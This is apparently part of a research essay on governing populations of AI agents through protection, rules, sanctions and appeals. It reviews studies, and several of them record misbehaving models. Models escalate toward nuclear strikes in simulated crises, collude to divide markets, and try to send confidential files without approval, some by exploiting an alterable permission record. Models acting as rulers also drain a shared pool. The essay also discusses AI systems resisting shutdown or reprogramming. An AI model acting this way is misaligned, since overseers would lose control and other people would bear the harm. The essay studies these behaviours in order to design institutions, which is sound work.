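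The party offering protection may also be the greatest danger to the agent. In the example, an agent that pays dues of 20 has a payoff of 65. If joining also creates a risk *r* that the protector will shut the agent down and leave it with nothing, joining is worthwhile only if 65(1 − *r*) is at least 40, so *r* can't exceed about 38%. Few protected states have faced a comparable risk, though the United States overthrew Panama's ruler in 1989 and the Soviet Union overthrew Hungary's government in 1956.

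Salib and Goldstein's law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) bases its argument on the threat of shutdown or reprogramming. It considers future AI systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The companies that own such systems can lawfully switch them off or reprogram them, and often have reason to. For example, an owner would prefer a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals to one that shares 40%. A system can't achieve its own goals if its owner shuts it down or alters them, so it has reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans reason to act more forcefully. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first.

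Threatening the system with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects its owner to shut it down. Promising never to shut it down might not work either, because humans could not credibly commit to that promise as AI systems became more capable. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let these systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI system might, for example, trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use for its own purposes. Courts could not enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But they could enforce billions of small bargains, and both sides would lose the value of future trade if they fought.

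Trade gives a possible attacker a reason to keep the victim in business, whereas insurance only reduces the victim's losses. But trade restrains an AI system only if the system values what it can get peacefully. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a post on an AI safety forum, guessed that misaligned systems would value their best peaceful option at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. One answer is to offer a system computing power to use as it likes, which it can value without sharing any human goals. Humans would then have to tolerate some of those uses.

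Hendrycks would instead withhold rights from AI systems for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems survive and spread. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how long humans can reliably shut down an AI system that resists. While they can, they lose little by withholding rights and have little need to bargain. If they are about to lose that ability, trade with AI systems becomes more attractive, but the courts that would enforce the contracts also become weaker. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore looks strongest in a period when neither side could be confident of winning a conflict.

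Acceptance is harder to interpret in agents than in states. Lake's subordinates accept an authority because the order it supplies is worth what they give up. A developer could instead train an agent to accept authority without any such bargain. The agent's acceptance would then be as poor evidence about the terms as the East German government's approval was about Soviet protection. It might still restrain the agent, perhaps with fewer resources than a guarantee would require. One way to distinguish trained acceptance from acceptance based on a bargain would be to withdraw the protection. An agent that had relied on the guarantee in the example would raise its spending from 5 to 20, while one whose restraint came entirely from training would not change its spending.

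### Would agents seek much power anyway?

The case for a protector is weaker if most AI agents would not seek much power. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks researchers have not shown that most agents would. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates three claims that are often conflated: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

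Several researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on counting the ways rewards can be assigned to outcomes. If an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three possible final states, and four different rewards are assigned at random to the four outcomes, shutting down will be best only a quarter of the time. More generally, for most ways of shuffling rewards among states, an agent does better by keeping more options open, and shutting down usually closes all of them.

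Thorstad replies that developers don't assign rewards at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would make helping a poor choice, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to mug her. He also imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either capable agents will see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, in which case counting states doesn't predict their behaviour, or developers can disarm dangerous agents by telling them about it.

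In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), he considers the argument that AI systems will seek power because developers will fail to give them the right goals. He agrees that goals will often be slightly wrong, but argues that a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is hardly a threat. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human control, or care so much about something else that it outweighs all other concerns. He also doubts that capable systems will pursue a badly worded goal literally. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but a chatbot's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to how an agent will act over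 many steps when its task is going badly.

Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is convincing, but it only partly undermines the case for a protector. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, and an arms race can begin when they seek much less. In the example with *b* = 0, neither agent wants power for its own sake, yet each spends a fifth of its resources guarding against the other. Scruples would help only if each agent could trust the other to have them. Selection doesn't depend on the theorems either. If Thorstad is right, *b* may often be low, and a guarantee leaves the least accumulation when *b* is low.

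*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals. But the idea may predict little, because we often can't tell which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Those agents would also be the hardest to restrain by agreement. An agent that could soon overpower everyone else has little use for a guarantee of protection from them, and a coalition may no longer be strong enough to stop it.

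### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Theories of anarchy predict that different actors will behave similarly if they face the same dangers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this prediction by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

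Payne gave each action a value that the models couldn't see. A value of 125 meant nuclear signalling without using the weapons, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes, and 1,000 full nuclear war. In a crisis over the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini climbed to 850 when they played each other, and their game ended in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. Payne concludes that the players' characteristics mattered more than the structure of the situation.

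If that is right, an authority can't expect the same guarantee to restrain every agent equally. Some agents may hold back with little protection, while others may keep escalating however safe they are. Developers' choices would then matter at least as much as the authority's rules, which fits Wendt's view that anarchy alone doesn't determine how actors treat each other.

But the situation also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. Payne treats this as an effect of framing, but a deadline also changes the incentives, because a player that is behind on the last turn has no later chance to recover. In the terms of Jervis's games, being caught unarmed had become more damaging. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different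 scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so the rules made restraint likely to lose. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. This doesn't show that agents would reject an authority's unfavourable rulings, because a concession in these games went to an enemy who could use it to win. The models also had no court to appeal to and no protector to compensate them for losses, so the games show how they behaved when they had to protect themselves, not how they would respond to guaranteed protection. The sample is also small, and newer models have since replaced all three.

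Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters reward answers they consider helpful and harmless, but he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's methods. If he is right, the restraint was real but conditional. Facing defeat at a deadline, GPT-5.2 chose actions as high as 950, though never 1,000, which is full nuclear war. It reached 1,000 twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

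In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to expect restraint from it and escalated as a result. Operators choosing between such models would have reason to drop the restrained one. This may be the best argument for combining training with protection. Training could make agents willing to hold back, and a protector that covered their losses could keep restraint from becoming a reason to replace them. Protection would also make agents less likely to face certain defeat, the condition under which GPT-5.2 stopped holding back.

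## Rules, records and sanctions for populations of AI agents

Suppose an authority limits each AI agent to 30 units of a shared supply of computing power. Someone has to write the rule, measure what each agent takes, decide whether an agent has taken too much, penalise it if so, and hear its operator's complaint if the decision looks wrong. A developer could instead train agents to respect the limit or state it in their instructions, but this would restrain only the agents that comply, whereas an institution outside the agents also penalises those that don't.

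### How a governance graph works

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an institution of this kind, called a governance graph, which maps the legal states an agent can be in and the transitions between them. In one version, an agent can be Active, Warned, Fined or Suspended, and its state determines which actions it may take. Each transition has a trigger, such as a repeated violation, and a cooldown, the time that must pass before the transition can apply to the same agent again. Some transitions lead to tighter restrictions and others lead back to Active.

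The rules are in a manifest, a public file that agents, operators and auditors can read. Each rule follows a grammar that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions. A complete rule states whom it covers, which action it concerns, whether it requires, permits or forbids that action, when it applies, and what happens if it is broken. The limit on computing power might read, "Any agent using the shared supply must not take more than 30 units while others are waiting, or else its status changes from Active to Warned."

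In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, a statement without an "or else", a consequence for breaking it, is only a norm. Pierucci and colleagues think that training and written instructions give agents norms, which a capable agent may override when they get in the way of its goal. The graph turns a norm into a rule by adding a consequence.

Two programs apply the manifest. The Oracle looks for violations in public evidence, such as records of actions and messages. The Controller then moves the offending agent to a new state and imposes the sanction. Both write to an append-only log, so an auditor can trace each sanction to the rule and the evidence behind it. The Controller can make only the transitions that the manifest lists, which limits the authority as well as the agents. Similarly, in Lake's theory, a subordinate country lets the dominant country regulate only some of its actions.

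How large must a sanction be? Pierucci and colleagues require it to exceed the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule. That is enough only if the Oracle catches every violation. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, allow for missed ones. Let *u* be the gain from breaking the rule, *f* the cost of the sanction, and *p* the probability that the institution imposes it. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

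*p* × *f* ≥ *u*

If a violation gains an agent 100 and the institution catches one violation in four, the sanction must be at least 400. The companion paper counts only one round's extra profit in *u*, but an agent that breaks the rule for four rounds before anyone notices has gained four times as much, and the sanction has to outweigh all of it.

The designer also has to decide how many states to include. A graph with only Active and Suspended needs about three settings, but the penalty for a small slip is then as severe as the penalty for systematic cheating. Careful agents may avoid legitimate actions as a result, while aggressive ones may keep breaking rules and accept an occasional suspension. The four-state version allows more proportionate penalties but needs at least 18 settings, each of which could be wrong.

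Pierucci and colleagues argue that checking a graph is much easier than checking agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together even if each agent is harmless alone, whereas the graph stays the same size however many agents join. The argument is persuasive about the effort of inspection, but checking the graph once isn't enough. Whether a sanction exceeds the gain from cheating depends on how much agents can gain, and a more capable newcomer, or a group acting together, may find a worthwhile violation that the designer never considered.

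### Two firms and a forbidden bargain

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a governance graph on collusion. In each simulation, two AI agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products. Every round they chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes on their strategy. The firms could collude by each leaving one product mostly to the other, and so profit at their customers' expense.

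The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each market with a competitive benchmark, in which neither firm could gain by changing its own output. A market scored 4, for example, if its concentration exceeded the benchmark by more than 80%. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against itself and the other two, and the researchers ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three conditions.

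In one condition, the agents had no rules. In another, their instructions included a ban on collusion and on dividing the market, with a warning that someone might monitor them. In the third, a firm could receive a warning, a fine of between 35% and 100% of a round's profit, or a suspension from the market under a governance graph. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

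| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects. It lowered the average collusion score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban.

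The threat of punishment was seldom enough. The institution imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first took effect around the fifth round on average. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. Suspensions were rare because the institution rejected 244 requests for them when the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Most of the agents seem to have learned from being punished, which is tolerable when the offence is overcharging but much less so when a single violation does lasting damage.

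The experiment overstates the effect of enforcement alone. Agents under the graph also received a notice every round with their own status, their rival's status and advice to spread production across both products. The collusion score partly measures how evenly firms spread production, so an agent could improve its score just by following the advice. Lower profits don't prove that collusion fell, since the fines came out of profits. The researchers also chose the graph's penalties through trial runs, while the written ban was a fixed text. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have separated the effect of punishment from the effect of information.

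Even so, the results bear on Hendrycks's worry that agents able to cooperate with one another could collude against humans. These agents colluded without talking to each other, and an outside institution broke up much of the collusion by making them compete. An authority meant to stop agents from racing for power, however, would have to do nearly the opposite and hold them to an agreement to hold back.

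### Agents that comply and agents that are contained

Written rules did much better in a study from POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave an agent a task involving a confidential file. A specialist at another organisation could do the work, but the agent was allowed to send the file there only with approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised removal of sensitive content. The agent earned 10 points for sending the file without permission, 9 for getting approval first, and 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the scenario, for keeping the task in-house.

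Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each went through 96 scenarios under six conditions. In some conditions, the agent was only told about the rule. In others, there was also a guard, a program that checked every action and blocked forbidden ones. When the guard blocked an action, the agent could choose another.

| Condition | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks completed without a violation |
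|---|---|---|
| No institution | 46 | 86.5% |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks an alterable record | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original authority | 0 | 95.6% |

The instructions for agents without an institution did not include the restriction, so their 46 violations reflect incentives rather than defiance. These agents committed no violations when the in-house option was worth 10 points, but the rate rose to about 21% when it was worth only 2.

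All 22 violations under the weaker guard occurred because it was designed to rely on a local record of who was allowed to see the file. In some scenarios, ordinary handling of the file could change that record even though the original restriction still stood. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations and Mistral Small 4 committed the other four. The stronger guard checked who had originally restricted the file and whether anyone with the authority to lift the restriction had done so.

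Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, say that an agent has an "illegitimate ability" when it can do something it has no right to do. For example, a broker who goes bankrupt loses the right to sell a client's goods, but still has the goods and can sell them. Their method searches a model of the whole process for such gaps, so that a designer can close them before anyone exploits them. It also finds duties that can no longer be performed, such as a broker's duty to sell goods that a creditor has seized. An institution that missed these would punish agents for not performing duties they had no way to perform.

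There were no violations under either the detailed rule or the stronger guard. Agents complied with the detailed rule, and none attempted a violation. Under the stronger guard, agents tried to break the rules in 51 episodes and the guard blocked every attempt, so the institution contained these agents without getting them to comply. In 44 of the 51 episodes, the agent went on to finish its task within the rules, which shows that an agent can still finish its work after an action is blocked.

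Containment works even if an agent is badly behaved, but it covers only the actions that pass through the guard. Compliance can also cover actions that nobody is watching, though it depends on how the agent reads its instructions. When Abdullah X varied the wording of the tasks, agents with the detailed rule violated it in 1.7% of episodes, while the stronger guard still let no violations through. An authority over agents with access to valuable or dangerous systems would want both. If it relied only on the guard, it might not notice its agents attempting violations more often, because the number of successful violations would stay at zero. It should therefore count blocked attempts as well.

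In a subordinate state, compliance without enforcement would be a sign of legitimacy. But the agents with the detailed rule may be following clear instructions regardless of who wrote them, rather than recognising a right to command. An experiment could test this by giving agents conflicting rules, some from the proper authority and some from an impostor, and seeing which they follow.

The POLIS rule, which worked, named particular actions and offered a permitted alternative that lost the agent only one point. The ban on collusion, which failed in the market, covered a pattern that develops over many rounds, and each firm was also told in the same text to maximise its own profit. A firm that specialises in what it makes cheaply may not recognise that it is dividing the market. Written rules may therefore be enough when an agent can tell at once whether an action breaks them and loses little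 by obeying. A ban on power-seeking would be harder to follow, since most steps an agent takes to gather resources look like ordinary work.

The POLIS finding of no violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which could mean 10,000 violations in a million decisions. Only one agent made choices in each episode, so the study provides little evidence about how populations behave. A smaller test with three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a similar pattern in the scenarios with the sharpest conflict. The violation rate fell from 40.3% without an institution to 13.9% under the weaker guard, and to zero under both the detailed rule and the stronger guard.

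### When a limit becomes a target

Abdullah X also ran an experiment in which four agents, acting at once, shared 100 units of computing power. Each agent saw what all four needed and asked for an amount. If they asked for more than 100 units in total, each received a proportional share. In two of the conditions, no request could count for more than 30 units, and these conditions differed only in whether the agents knew the number.

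Some agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 once they knew the limit. Such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 among agents told to serve only their own operator, and from 2 to 16 among agents told to maximise the welfare of the whole group. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both numbers to zero.

The effect is small, but it matters when an authority publishes its limits, as in the governance graph, because agents may treat a limit as an entitlement. Hiding the limit would be a poor solution, because operators could not plan around it or check that the authority applied it fairly. The added instruction has fewer drawbacks, although it again relies on agents to comply.

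A less expected result was that, with no limit on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini agents used computing power less efficiently when told to maximise everyone's welfare than when told to serve only their own operators. Agents serving their own operators asked for what they needed, and the group's efficiency was 0.997. Under the welfare instruction, agents asked for much more than they needed, and efficiency fell to 0.825. Some had reasoned that they should request enough for the whole group, and these requests added up. A hidden limit of 30 raised efficiency to 0.958, and charging more when demand was high raised it to 0.968. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis, so it needs a dedicated test. If it holds up, agents can overclaim resources without fear or greed, and a limit would protect each of them from the others' mistakes.

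### Appeals and human authority

An Oracle that relies on statistical patterns will sometimes flag agents that have broken no rule. In the market experiment, a firm fined by mistake could regain good standing by waiting or changing its production, but it could not contest the fine. Pierucci and colleagues expect the log to help resolve disputes, but it can do so only if someone independent can reconsider the evidence it records.

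Current systems seldom provide ways to undo an agent's actions or contest its decisions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of agent systems and related designs, found only two that clearly described how to recover from or undo an agent's actions. The only clear provision it found for contesting a decision came from general design research, not a working agent system. The review's main concern is people who never chose to use the agent, since they may not even be able to find out whose process to challenge.

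*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests judging an appeals process by whether people affected by a decision can see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy they can understand. It draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept decisions more readily if they have had a say and been treated respectfully and neutrally. There is little reason to assume that AI agents respond the same way, but their operators are people, and an operator who thinks the institution is arbitrary can take the agent elsewhere.

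*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fuller system of rules, sanctions and appeals for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. If an agent disputes an accepted entry, a new panel with none of the original reviewers considers it. An unclear result goes to an arbiter, and a contested ruling goes to a human. Sanctions for misbehavior range from warnings, through slower access, to bans. Many agents don't remember earlier sessions and so may not learn from a warning, so the system enforces the restrictions itself and notifies the operator. It temporarily quarantines agents that seem to be malfunctioning, without counting this against them.

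The protocol has a flaw as a model of justice. Only agents with a high reputation may file ordinary disputes, and a sanction lowers an agent's reputation, so a sanctioned agent could lose the right to file a dispute just when it has the most reason to file one. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never triggered the sanctions or the limits on disputes, so it doesn't show whether they work.

An appeal can also make a correct decision wrong. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) studied AI reviewers with the power to overrule another agent, and found that two models differed substantially in how often they corrected wrong decisions and overturned correct ones. Giving reviewers an explicit list of permitted actions stopped one model from overturning correct decisions, but that model then declined useful corrections as well.

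In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam sets out seven principles for institutions whose members are AI agents. Several of them concern authority. An institution should allocate authority by explicit rules, record decisions with their reasons, and let independent appeals overturn them. An agent that judges others should hold its position only as long as it performs well. Törnberg warns that this could reward conformity and concentrate power among established judges.

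Independence is harder to achieve for AI agents than for people. Five agents on a panel may all make the same mistake if they run on the same model. For scientific reviewing, Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, if possible, different model families, and having them record their judgments before they see anyone else's. The same precautions make sense for appeals.

He also insists that humans decide what the institution is for and which risks it may take, while agents choose how to pursue those goals. The humans in charge must answer to the people their decisions affect. Since anyone can copy or replace an agent, an identifiable operator has to be accountable for it, with records of what the agent did and which model it used. The institution could then count operators instead of agents, which would also help with the agent that splits into ten copies to claim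 ten shares. An operator could still register several companies, but the law already has remedies for this.

Törnberg derives his principles mostly from research on human institutions and presents them as hypotheses to test. He runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that puts five of the principles into practice, with persistent operators, published rules and a public record of decisions. The journal shows that such an institution is possible, but not yet that it works better than the alternatives. Some evidence suggests that the design of authority matters when agents hold it. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put AI agents in simulated government posts and found that the structure of government affected rule-breaking and abuse more than the choice of model did, at least among models that did not misbehave almost all the time.

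### Punishment without protection

The earlier example of two agents that can attack each other shows what goes wrong if an authority offers only one side of Lake's exchange. Each agent spent 20 of its 100 units on defence and ended up with 40 when it had no protection, but spent 5 when it had the guarantee.

Suppose an authority forbids agents to spend more than 5 units but guarantees nothing. If both obey, each ends up with 55, so both benefit from the rule. But an agent that secretly spends 15 while its rival obeys ends up with 65. To deter cheating, the expected penalty must therefore exceed 10 units. If the authority catches one cheat in four, the penalty itself must exceed 40 units, two-fifths of what the agent started with. With the guarantee, each agent would choose to spend 5 anyway, so the authority needs no penalty for overspending.

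Protection also fails without punishment. An agent outside the guarantee still benefits from its rival's lighter defences, so expelling agents that don't pay their dues could reward them for leaving. The authority must also fine them or impose some other loss.

By this standard, the governance graph in the market experiment only punished the firms. It protected customers, while the firms lost profits and gained only a way back to good standing. Firms in that position have good reason to evade the rules or leave. The guard in the POLIS study protected the organisation that owned the file, which gives an operator a reason to want such a guard, but it did not make the agent itself safer. The limit on shared computing power came closer to an exchange, since each agent gave up the chance to take more and gained some security against others doing so.

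Agents that write their own rules can give themselves some limited protection. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and voted on rules that could fine heavy fishing, move resources from one agent to another, or expel a member. When fish were abundant, this self-government made the whole group's survival 22.5 percentage points more likely. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support everyone.

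Other designs have no central enforcer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents dealing with a proven rule-breaker each limit what they let it do, in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once it has made amends. The legal consequences fall on the person or company behind the agent. The agents' sanctions resemble Boehm's account of weaker individuals restraining a stronger one, and they work as a punishment because the rule-breaker stands to lose the cooperation of others. It is unknown whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's behaviour.

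Shared marketplaces offer the clearest protection among these designs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a company that mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. The company corrects the limit during the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The company can then use the marketplace's dispute process, and a cooling-off period would let it cancel the deal. Verified identities and a shared log that nobody can secretly alter would help establish what happened. The marketplace could also suspend agents whose prices suggest collusion.

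Operators in these marketplaces accept monitoring and possible suspension in exchange for more reliable agreements. Reid and colleagues advise operators to assume that any unknown agent outside such a marketplace may be hostile, which leaves operators to protect themselves. But a marketplace mainly protects against bad deals. It doesn't restore an agent after an attack or guarantee it computing power, and those are the risks that would give an agent reason to build up reserves.

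A governance graph could include such guarantees with little structural change, because each state already lists what an agent may not do and could also list what the institution owes the agent. An Active agent might have a right to a fixed supply of computing power and to restoration from a clean copy after an attack. A Suspended agent might lose the computing power but keep the copy. Suspension would then not threaten the agent's existence, so the agent would have less reason to resist. Researchers could run the same agents with and without these guarantees and measure how much computing power they try to hold in reserve.

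## How language-model agents behave under a ruler

The governance graph gives its Controller almost no discretion. Other researchers have put AI agents under a ruler, usually another AI agent, that makes its own decisions. Their results seem to conflict. In one simulated society, robbery almost disappeared once every agent had submitted to the same ruler. In another, agents that managed a shared resource well as equals usually destroyed it when one of them was king.

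### Nine agents that could rob each other

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a small society of GPT-3.5 agents to test Hobbes's account of how people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Later models have overtaken GPT-3.5, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still worth examining because its agents could trade obedience for protection.

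Each of the nine agents started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away, though no agent ever gave anything away. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, a random draw weighted by the two agents' strength decided the fight. If it conceded, it became the robber's subordinate for good. The superior could take any amount of the subordinate's land or food without resistance, and was supposed to protect the subordinate from everyone else. If the superior later conceded to a third agent, all its subordinates passed to that agent too.

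Dai and colleagues call the society a commonwealth once everyone has submitted to one agent. In the run they describe in detail, this took 21 days. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39.1% of actions before the commonwealth to 3.7% afterwards, and robbery that the victim resisted fell from 31.2% to 1.0%. Farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%, and offers to trade rose from 13.2% to 22.8%. The agents accepted a similar share of those offers, about a third before the commonwealth and 30% afterwards.

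Longer memories helped the commonwealth form. Agents normally remembered the last 30 events that involved them. When they remembered only one day, the commonwealth took more than 90 days on average and did not always form. Dai and colleagues reason that agents with longer memories recall how their fights ended, and so realize sooner that conceding would benefit them. The correlation between memory and the time the commonwealth took to form was modest (−0.38), so memory accounts for about 15% of the variation.

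An agent whose strength was two standard deviations above its opponent's would win only about 60% of their fights. Losing streaks therefore depended heavily on luck, and the agent that became ruler was not necessarily the strongest.

### What the instructions had already settled

The agents' instructions pointed them toward both the war and the way out of it. The instructions said that no ethical considerations restrained the agents and that robbing was a way to gain food in the beginning. The agents hardly needed to rob to live, since a day's farming on 10 units of land produced 5 units of food on average. The instructions also told victims to concede only after losing many times to the same robber. Much of the effect of memory may therefore come from agents following this advice, which they can't do if they don't remember their defeats.

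The rules also made a single ruler likely, as long as agents sometimes conceded. Submission was permanent and subordinates moved with their superior, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents had limited lifespans and scarce resources but no such rules. Some tried to set up forms of government, but the outcomes differed from run to run.

The instructions told subordinates that their superior would punish anyone who robbed them, but "punish" was not among the actions a superior could choose. The instructions also barred subordinates from acting against their superior, and one passage said that agents could rob only superiors and independent agents. Once everyone had submitted, an agent that received both instructions was not allowed to rob anyone. So part of the drop in robbery reflects a ban rather than a ruler keeping order.

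We also don't know how well the ruler treated its subjects. Each of the nine agents acts once a day, so the ruler takes about 11% of all actions. Robbery made up only 3.7% of actions, so the ruler can't have robbed its subjects on more than about a third of its days. But Dai and colleagues counted robberies but not how much the robber took. A ruler could take everything a subject owned in one robbery, so subjects may have been safer but no better off.

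The commonwealth's peace was also fragile, because it depended on the model sometimes giving less typical answers. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most likely words, the agents did nothing but rob and resist at a moderate setting.

Even if none of this were true, the experiment could not show that protected agents arm less, because each agent's strength was fixed and no agent could choose how much to arm.

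### A king over a shared pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes SovSim, a simulation in which four agents share a pool worth $120. The simulation adapts a laboratory experiment by James Cox, James Walker and Elinor Ostrom. In each of up to 12 rounds, an agent can take up to $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the agents can together take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends.

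Borah compared four sets of rules. In the first, the agents are equals and decide simultaneously. In the second, a boss decides last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a king also decides last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the others decide, and may lie about it.

The table shows how many of each model's five runs lasted all 12 rounds. The same model played every role in a run.

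| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
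| All models (out of 55) | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Averaged over the models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower under a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower under a king, and 87.3% lower under a king who could lie.

Most of these kings acted against their own interests. If an agent takes *z* and *R* remains after everyone has taken their share, its payoff for the round is

*z*/3 + *R*/4

Ruining the commons was a mistake even for a completely selfish king. Suppose the king's three subjects take $12 each from a full pool, leaving $84. A king that takes all of it earns $28 and ends the game. A king that takes $24 earns $23 and leaves enough for the pool to refill. If it does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the 12th and last, it earns $281 in total.

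The models seemed to understand this when asked. Borah gave six of them a separate test that asked them to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. They answered correctly at least 92% of the time, but only GPT-4o and o3 ever kept the pool from running out under a king. A model's answers about what a ruler should do are evidently a poor predictor of how it will rule.

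GPT-4o's restraint seems to come more from planning ahead than from a sense of duty. In the runs Borah examined closely, GPT-4o as king took about $15 in each round before the last and about $75 in the last. The stated reason was that sustainability no longer needed to be considered. An authority that holds back only because it expects to rule for a long time may stop when it expects to be replaced.

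Role names don't seem to explain the results. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it in all five. Borah did not repeat this check with the other nine models.

The subjects changed their behaviour too. Averaged over the eleven models, they took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 9% of their decisions as equals and 53% under a king. Part of this increase arises because each agent's fair share shrinks with the pool. But that does not explain most of the overuse by o4-mini's subjects, who took too much every time, because most of their games lasted only one round, which started with a full pool. GPT-5's subjects often reasoned that cooperation was pointless if the king could take whatever they left. Like states in a security dilemma, they took more because they could not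 trust someone else, in this case the ruler, to hold back.

A society can also survive because its subjects let the ruler take more than they do. In the GPT-5 runs, the boss took close to $30 in every round while each worker took about $9. The total stayed just below the sustainable limit, so all five runs count as successes.

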